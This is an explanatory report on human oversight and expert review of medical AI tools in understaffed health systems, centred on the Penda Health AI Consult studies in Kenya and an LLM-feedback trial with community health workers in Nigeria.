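# Human-in-the-loop and expert review of medical AI in low-resource settings

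## Who can check a medical AI where doctors are scarce

Medical AI is software that interprets images, test results or written notes to help health workers diagnose and treat patients. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who can accept, change or reject an AI output before it affects a patient. Some systems add expert review, in which someone with more training than the tool's user checks the outputs before or after they are used. Both safeguards depend on a competent person being available. Low-resource settings, meaning health systems or clinics short of staff, money, equipment or specialist support, often have no such person, and this shortage of expertise is usually why the AI was brought in.

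Medical AI is easier to check where specialists are already at work, as in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two readers ordinarily examine each mammogram. In a randomised trial there, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A clinic without a radiologist has no such workload to cut, and perhaps nobody who can tell a good reading from a bad one. The same difficulty arises with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions or comment on clinical notes. *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), from the global health nonprofit PATH, lists "limited local capacity for oversight" among the risks of giving such tools to health workers in poorer countries.

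### The workers who do the checking

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial in Kenya. The average across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9 per 1,000, about thirteen times as many (OECD, *Health at a Glance 2025*, 2025).

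Counts vary with the method. The World Health Organization, WHO (2024), put its African Region at 5.33 doctors per 10,000 people in 2022, or about 0.5 per 1,000. That region includes Algeria, which has far more doctors than most countries south of the Sahara, and WHO relies heavily on what governments report. The GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, adjusted such records against surveys and censuses. Their estimates for 2023, per 10,000 people, include these:

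| | Doctors | Nurses | Midwives | Community health workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 | 14.5 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| Nigeria | 1.7 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Rwanda | 9.5 | 11.9 | 1.3 | 34.6 |
| India | 10.5 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| Pakistan | 8.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Thailand | 11.9 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 149.0 |
| High-income countries | 36.5 | 121.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

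The estimates are rough, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 6.6 for Kenyan doctors. Our World in Data also cautions that national averages hide the situation in rural areas, since health staff cluster in cities.

Where doctors are scarce, other health workers provide much of the care. In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. A Kenyan clinical officer has a three-year diploma and a licence to diagnose and prescribe, but often has no senior colleague to consult. Nurses and midwives run wards and deliver babies, frequently without a doctor in the building. Community health workers have short training, give basic care and refer patients to others. India alone has more than a million of one type, the Accredited Social Health Activists. Nigeria's community health extension workers, despite the similar name, train for about three years. Developers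 now build AI tools for all these workers, who in most clinics are also the first people able to notice that a tool is wrong.

It is uncertain how often health workers would notice an AI's mistakes. Health workers in the African region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), so about one case in four gets both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. This is a strong reason to give these workers help, but also a reason to doubt that they can reliably correct the help they get. Spotting a mistake in a proposed answer may still be easier than producing the answer unaided.

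A lack of funding also contributes to the shortage. WHO estimates that the region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024. A ministry that wanted more people to check AI outputs might find it harder to pay them than to recruit them.

### Four places for a human check

A health system can place a human check at four points: approval before anyone uses an output, the treating worker's decision at the visit, escalation of selected cases to an expert, and a later audit of a sample. Each check catches different errors, and their costs differ greatly.

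Under an approval system, a reviewer reads every AI output and releases or blocks it. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, call this "verification" and recommend it for high-risk diagnosis such as cancer screening, where a missed case does severe harm. Approval can stop a bad output from reaching the patient. It cannot correct for a symptom that nobody recorded, and it delays every case, including the large majority in which the AI was right. It also takes up doctors' time. If a doctor needs three minutes per output, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours, more than a working week.

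Checking the AI's advice during the visit needs no extra staff. The treating health worker reads the advice with the patient in the room and decides what to do. Most clinical decision support, software that advises a health worker on diagnosis, tests or treatment and leaves the decision to them, depends on this check. The worker can repeat a measurement, ask another question, or see that a child looks sicker than the notes suggest. But the worker cannot catch a mistake that lies beyond their own training, which is where they most need advice. Olawade and colleagues consider this arrangement suitable for moderate-risk decisions such as emergency triage and drug dosing. For intensive care and surgery, they want the physician to be the primary decision-maker and the AI to serve only as support.

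Escalation saves expert time by sending the expert only some cases, such as those with a high risk score or those in which the worker disagrees with the software. An expert who reviews one output in ten needs 5 hours per 1,000 outputs instead of 50. But if the software wrongly labels a patient healthy and the worker has no doubts, rules like these won't send the case to the expert. Escalation also does little good if the expert answers after the patient has gone home.

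An audit comes too late to help the patients whose cases it reviews, unless the clinic can call them back. Audits are meant to find failures that no single visit would reveal. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when an independent evaluation found that it performed poorly. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff had not noticed this in routine use. An audit can still miss rare failures if its sample is too small. If 1% of outputs are harmful, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful outputs (0.99^100), and needs to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

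### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer in any of these positions needs knowledge, information about the patient, time, and the authority to overrule the software.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts were less likely than others to follow it. People with more confidence in their own judgement were also less likely to follow it, which is less reassuring because confident people are not always skilled.

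A specialist in a distant city may know far more medicine than the nurse who took the history and still miss the AI's error, because the specialist sees only what the nurse wrote down. The AI usually works from the same record. If the record omits a drug allergy, the AI can recommend a dangerous prescription and the specialist can approve it.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, which had to cover the history, the examination, the prescription and any reading of AI advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* cites several authors who worry that clinicians rely too heavily on software when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. This concern is plausible, though largely unmeasured, and it applies most to understaffed clinics.

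Formal authority to overrule a medical AI can be weak in practice. According to the same review, users may feel compelled to follow a system because it draws on far more data than they have. A junior worker who wrongly overrules the software may also find that harder to defend than following it. Olawade and colleagues recommend presenting outputs as suggestions, recording that the decision is the human's, and settling in advance who is liable.

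### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the software is wrong about ten patients, and a nurse would judge eight of them correctly on her own but only five after reading its advice. The bias has caused three additional errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Omissions are a particular problem for approval systems, because a reviewer has nothing to approve or reject when the software gives no warning.

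To measure the bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in reading X-rays, recorded each participant's answer before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall. The drop was largest, at 9.6 points, among students, who were the least equipped to check the software. The effect may differ in size among experienced clinical officers in a Kenyan clinic, but the result suggests that incorrect feedback could lower their accuracy too.

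### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and threshold

Many medical AI tools sort people by whether they need a further test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. If 20 out of 1,000 people have the disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of them and misses 2. Of the 980 people without it, the tool clears 882 and wrongly flags 98.

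The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy, is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%. Both depend on how common the disease is, so a tool with the same error rates in two towns can produce mostly false alarms in only one of them. If 200 of the 1,000 people were sick, the same tool would flag 180 of them and 80 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would rise to 69%.

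A result at or above the threshold score triggers a further test or a referral. Suppose the tool scores people from 0 to 100 and the clinic lowers its threshold from 60 to 40. Sensitivity might rise to 95% and specificity fall to 80%. In the original group of 1,000, the tool would find 19 of the 20 sick people, one more than before, but it would also wrongly flag 196 healthy people instead of 98, and someone would have to follow up the extra 98. Programmes that use software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis must choose a threshold, which largely determines how much work reaches staff and which patients no human looks at again.

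### Harm that passes a check, and good advice that does not

A simple formula puts the quality of the AI and the quality of the check together:

harm that passes = outputs × share harmful × (1 − share caught)

Here, an output is "harmful" if acting on it would hurt a patient. If the software produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them harmful, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, they miss 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 25. Either halving the share of harmful outputs or raising the share caught from 50% to 75% would reduce the number missed to 12.5.

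The share of harmful outputs caught depends on what reviewers see as well as on how good they are. If an escalation rule sends an excellent expert 40% of the harmful outputs, and the expert stops 90% of those, only 36% are caught. A mediocre reviewer who saw everything and caught half would do better. Two independent reviewers who each caught half would together catch 75%, but adding a second reviewer helps less than this suggests when both read the same incomplete notes, because they will tend to miss the same things. An audit doesn't stop any harmful outputs in the batch it examines, but it reduces later harm if someone uses its findings to fix the software or withdraw it.

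Half may be a realistic estimate of the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each one. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they were told after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. They might have caught more errors in practice, where patients' health is at stake and they can examine the patient. The study also had no comparison without AI, so the 50% reflects both automation bias and lack of knowledge.

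The same participants also made the opposite error, rejecting 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%). At that rate, reviewers in the example above would discard about 156 of the 950 sound outputs while stopping 25 harmful ones. Many of those rejections might do no harm, because the clinician's own plan was just as good, but others would deprive patients of the benefit for which the clinic adopted the software. A fair test of human review has to count both errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on the formula but make the tool useless.

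Olawade and colleagues conclude from their review that clinicians working with AI outperform both clinicians and AI working alone. Sánchez found that AI assistance improved clinicians' performance in tasks such as detecting growths during a colonoscopy, but not in open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that he identified, physicians with access to the LLM GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases and a model that newer ones have since outperformed, and Sánchez found no eligible study from Latin America. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Olawade and colleagues' conclusion, because the physicians had access to better answers and mostly did not use them. Similarly, in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, an LLM tool for clinical officers, which involved real patients, experts judged most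 of the sampled advice safe, but the clinical officers often did not follow it.

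## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night and staffed mainly by clinical officers. Penda's AI Consult tool uses an LLM to comment on the notes a clinical officer types during a visit. The officer then decides how to respond, usually with the patient still in the room. Researchers have studied this arrangement in a review of past records, a comparison of clinicians with and without the tool, and a randomised trial.

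Penda is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics. It has had electronic records since 2017, has laboratories and pharmacies on site, and regularly audits its clinicians' work. Before it used LLMs, it had fixed-rule reminders for common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that these reminders and other quality work raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

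### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. The clinical officer typed the patient's symptoms, examination findings, test results, diagnosis and prescriptions into the electronic record as usual. To get advice, the officer pressed a button and chose one of four requests: a long commentary on the whole case, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan, or (from September) a critique of the notes. The software then sent OpenAI's LLM GPT-4o everything the officer had entered for that visit, without the patient's identity, and no other information.

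Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. They also interviewed staff to learn why clinicians did not use it in so many visits. Some clinicians used the tool only for cases they judged complex or ambiguous. Obong’o and colleagues see this as a weakness of any tool that runs only on request, because overconfident clinicians will not request it.

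The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically rather than on request. Each time the officer fills in and leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, along with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give sample cases. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but does not have to change the plan.

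In one case that Korom and colleagues describe, an officer saw a 17-month-old with diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug. The officer removed the metronidazole after a red alert that the stool test had found no parasite that would call for it. Njeri told NPR that she had thought a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. GPT-4o raised a yellow alert based only on the fast heart rate in the baby's record, which prompted her to listen to his chest with a stethoscope. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

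Penda's designers first considered showing alerts when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced so many alerts about gaps in the patient's history that the designers raised the threshold for marking those gaps red, while keeping red for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse. A lower threshold would have caught more gaps, but officers might have stopped reading the alerts.

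### The safety review of 2024

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined the button version as clinicians used it from July to September 2024. A panel of 30 Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from a random sample of those in which the clinician had asked for the long commentary. They compared the clinician's notes from before the advice, GPT-4o's answer and the final notes. Most records had one reviewer, and a random tenth had two. The sample may not represent ordinary use, since the long commentary made up only 15% of the requests that Obong’o and colleagues counted, compared with 61% for the short summary.

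In 547 records (37%), the reviewers saw a safety concern in the clinician's initial notes, written before the AI had any part in the visit. The most common concern was an inappropriate medicine. In 137 of the 547, they judged the possible harm to be severe or life-threatening.

The reviewers found potentially harmful advice less often in GPT-4o's answers. They found it in 115 answers (7.8%), and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78. The most common problems were inappropriate medicines and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. GPT-4o also invented or misread facts in 50 answers. For example, it read "FGC", the clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it treated a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

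Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. They therefore caught 42% of the harmful answers, somewhat less than the 50% in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment with fictional cases. The formula for harm that passes a check gives:

1,469 × 7.8% × (1 − 42%) ≈ 67

About 78 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, and 46 of those affected the final notes. If the check fails only when clinicians adopt a harmful answer in full, they caught 78% and let 25 through.

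These figures probably overstate the danger. Penda's quality team reviewed what happened to the patients and found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases and found that many were judgement calls and that most were omissions, in which the AI failed to correct an existing error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes.

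In an earlier audit, Penda's quality team scored 99 answers from the first version of AI Consult and rated none of them unsafe. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by that team's standards, a random sample of 99 would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. Sampling luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Either the two groups of reviewers saw different kinds of answers, or they disagreed about what counts as harmful.

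### Good advice ignored and bad advice adopted

The button version also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes, though less often than the paper's abstract implies. In the abstract, Agweyu and colleagues write that the advice "fully mitigated" a risk in the initial notes in 118 encounters, but their results show full mitigation in 67 of these and partial mitigation in the other 51. The two percentages beside the figure in the abstract also have different denominators. The 8.0% is all 118 as a share of the 1,469 encounters, and the 12.1% is the 67 fully mitigated cases as a share of the 552 encounters in which clinicians changed their notes because of the advice. The number of harmful answers that reached the final notes is also 67, by coincidence.

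The advice reduced a risk in 118 encounters and put harmful content into the notes in 67. Counting only full effects, it reduced a risk in 67 encounters and put harmful content into the notes in 25. Both comparisons favour the tool, but neither accounts for how serious each harm was.

Clinicians lost much more of the possible benefit by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 420 encounters they kept a risky plan from their initial notes, and GPT-4o had given helpful guidance in 362 of those. They ignored more than five helpful answers for every harmful one they adopted.

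Agweyu and colleagues calculate, however, that clinicians followed a higher proportion of the harmful advice (58%, or 67 out of 115) than of the beneficial advice (22%). The 22% is consistent with 118 out of the 547 records whose initial notes raised a safety concern.

Agweyu and colleagues offer two explanations for why clinicians neglect good advice. Unjustified confidence may lead them to keep their first plan, or they may have lost trust in the tool after it gave answers that did not fit Kenyan practice. In the interviews by Obong'o and colleagues, clinicians complained that the tool recommended medicines not sold in Kenya and tests not usually done at their clinics, and that it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. A clinician who has seen a few such answers may not read the next one carefully.

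Neither explanation accounts for why clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than good advice, a question Agweyu and colleagues leave to further research. Part of the reason may be how the reviewers counted adoption. If GPT-4o endorses a wrong prescription that is already in the notes, the clinician "adopts" the harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas benefiting from good advice requires changing something. A busy clinician who left every plan unchanged would therefore seem to accept harmful advice and ignore good advice, even without trusting the AI at all.

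The review had no comparison group, and clinicians may have used the button mostly for harder cases, so the review could not establish whether AI Consult improved patients' care.

### The 2025 rollout with OpenAI

Penda's next study did have a comparison group. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports 39,849 visits, with 20,859 in the AI group and 18,990 in the comparison group. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

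OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to look for errors in the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues treated February as a settling-in period and took their main results from March and April:

| Type of error | Relative reduction, settling-in period | Relative reduction, main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
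|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means the error rate fell by about 7 percentage points. Since that was a relative reduction of 12.7%, treatment errors must have fallen from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The same calculation shows diagnostic errors falling from about 35% to 29%. The improvement is substantial, but by these doctors' standards about half of the visits with AI Consult still involved a treatment error.

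The doctors often disagreed. When two scored the same visit on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the type of error. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement. A bigger worry is that the doctors judged care from written notes, which can leave out much of what happened during the visit. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may have come from clinicians writing down more of what they already did.

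### The coaching behind the results

At first the alerts had little effect. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert in at least one category was still red. Early in the rollout, this rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not.

Penda then tried to change how clinicians used the tool. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, discussed real cases in training sessions and coached individuals. It told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. It also asked them to type their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing the record after the patient left to collect medicines. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

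The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors more than doubled after the settling-in period. Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that the coaching worked, and the coaching probably contributed. But Penda's engineers also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during February, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Since the first alert comes before any correction, clinicians in the AI group were apparently making fewer mistakes even before an alert prompted them. These clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

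Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rates counts every remaining red alert against them, including those they were right to overrule. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The reviewing doctors found no treatment error in 32% of the visits that ended with a red treatment alert. Clinicians whose managers watch the rate have a reason to give in to alerts they should overrule, which weakens the human check on the AI.

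The opposite problem was about as common. The reviewing doctors found an error in 34% of visits where the final treatment alert was green. An officer who takes a green alert to mean the treatment is fine could miss these errors, which is the kind of omission that automation bias encourages.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other. At that rate, an officer who sees 20 patients would need over an hour more.

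Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the calls.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the AI's advice did not cause the harm in any of them. Two reports concerned patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without access to the tool. The software had recorded several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but did not show them to the clinician. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen in the AI group. Red alerts had recommended oxygen, but the visit took place early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

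OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) pointed out that two studies of the same tool in Kenya had different results. The safety review and the rollout study are compatible, because an AI tool can introduce errors into some visits and still reduce the total number of errors, and Penda had redesigned the tool by the time of the rollout.

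### The randomised trial

The rollout study measured errors in notes. Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better, in a trial at Penda's clinics from April to July 2025. In the trial, 52 clinical officers used the automatic version of AI Consult and 51 used the same electronic records without it. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not easily forget the AI's advice from one patient to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

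The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in. Two reviewed each event, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve through discussion.

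Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups, and a value below 1 means the odds were lower with AI Consult. The raw counts give about 1.08, so the odds were slightly higher with AI Consult. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues obtained 0.77. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Because this range includes 1, the trial did not establish any effect.

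The adjusted result points the other way probably because the two groups attended different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's. The Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to report a failure, the group with more patients there will look worse even if its care is better. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

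| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment largely removes this distortion by comparing patients in similar circumstances. Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. Differences between individual officers, some of whom saw many more patients than others, could also have contributed.

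The estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### What the trial could not detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Detecting a reduction of a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take more than 30,000 patients, according to a standard calculation using the trial's own assumptions about the similarity of patients who see the same officer. The trial had fewer than a third of that number and would probably have missed such an effect.

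Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported was a decrease in the adjusted odds and was not statistically significant. The actual number of failures was higher with AI Consult.

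The trial was even less informative about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. After adjustment, the odds of these events with AI Consult could plausibly have been anywhere from 70% lower to nearly twice as high. The family physicians did not attribute any of them to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of equal safety. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, the trial's sponsor, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

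The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

The family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that care improved as well as records.

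The evidence that AI Consult improved care is weaker than the evidence that it improved records. The software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into the notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading the AI's text. The researchers mostly found no difference in the specific decisions they examined. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could have missed a real improvement.

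One modest sign of a change in prescribing was that antibiotic spending, after adjustment, was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult. GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff to use it.

An improvement in decisions might not show up in the main outcome. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A child with a viral cold will usually recover whether or not the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda's existing standards were also fairly high, and 14 days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, for example.

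Some of the failures also depended on patients' choices. The rollout study had found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care by whether it meets their expectations of medicine. If so, when an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to return with the same complaint, which the trial could count as a failure.

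The comparison group may also have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, in the same company. Any officer who had learned from the alerts in the spring and then joined the group without AI Consult would still have applied those lessons, making the tool look less useful.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

To examine the human check itself, the panel of family physicians reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts from the trial and what the officers did about it. The results in Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram break down as follows:

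| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe, yet officers fully followed only 19.5% of it. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). In most of these, 487, the officer had followed part of the advice. In 214 the officer had followed none of it, and in 15 the officer had followed all of it when they should not have.

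Officers rejected 17 (40%) of the 42 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice and followed the other 25 at least partly. The formula gives 1,000 × 4.2% × (1 − 40%) ≈ 25. The share caught is close to the 42% in the safety review, although 42 alerts are too few for a precise estimate. This share is also harder to attribute to inertia, because a red alert calls for a change to the officer's plan.

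Ignoring good advice was again the more common mistake. Officers took no action on 206 alerts that the panel rated definitely or mostly safe, about eight times the number of unsafe alerts they followed. But they now followed a higher proportion of the safe alerts, 78% at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe ones. The 2024 review had found the reverse, but it measured whether good advice reduced a risk, which is a stricter test than whether the clinician followed some of it.

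The panel may have missed an officer's good reason for ignoring an alert, such as something the patient said, if the officer did not write it down. The physicians also had to read GPT-4o's advice to rate it, which may have influenced their view of what the officer should have done. The review covered only red alerts, so the panel could not count the errors that GPT-4o failed to flag.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on patients. Officers could ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it. In the rollout study, coaching and rankings had halved the share of visits left in red, so Penda has a way to make officers follow more of the advice. None of the three studies measured whether officers under that pressure also accept more wrong advice.

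## Doctors who saw the patient and doctors who read the notes, in Nigeria

The expert panels that reviewed AI Consult judged care from written notes and never met the patients. In a study in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, physicians examined patients and then judged whether an LLM had improved a health worker's plans for them (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Academic physicians who judged some of the same cases from written notes thought the LLM had clearly helped, but the physicians who had seen the patients noticed little difference.

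The health workers were community health extension workers. According to *IyàwóBench* (2026), a set of test cases for LLMs, these workers make up most of the staff at Nigeria's roughly 30,000 primary health centres. They generally work under a nurse or physician, but in rural areas they may be the main providers of care. The study took place at two private clinics that were better staffed than most public ones.

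### Two plans for every patient

At each visit, one of 21 health workers questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a note containing the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan. The plan could depend on a test result, such as giving a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive. The clinic's software then sent the note to a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The researchers had instructed the model to respond as a supervising physician would, with a few short recommendations that the clinic could carry out. After reading them, the health worker could revise the plan. The researchers had told the health workers that the feedback might be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with.

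A physician then saw the patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither the health worker's original plan nor the revised one affected the patient's care. Research staff then offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at all the results and rated the health worker's two plans. The software labelled the plans A and B at random, so the physician did not know which one the health worker had written after the AI's feedback.

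This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between clinics or patients cannot distort the result the way they probably distorted the raw figures from the Kenyan trial. The design also gives the rater information that the health worker may have missed.

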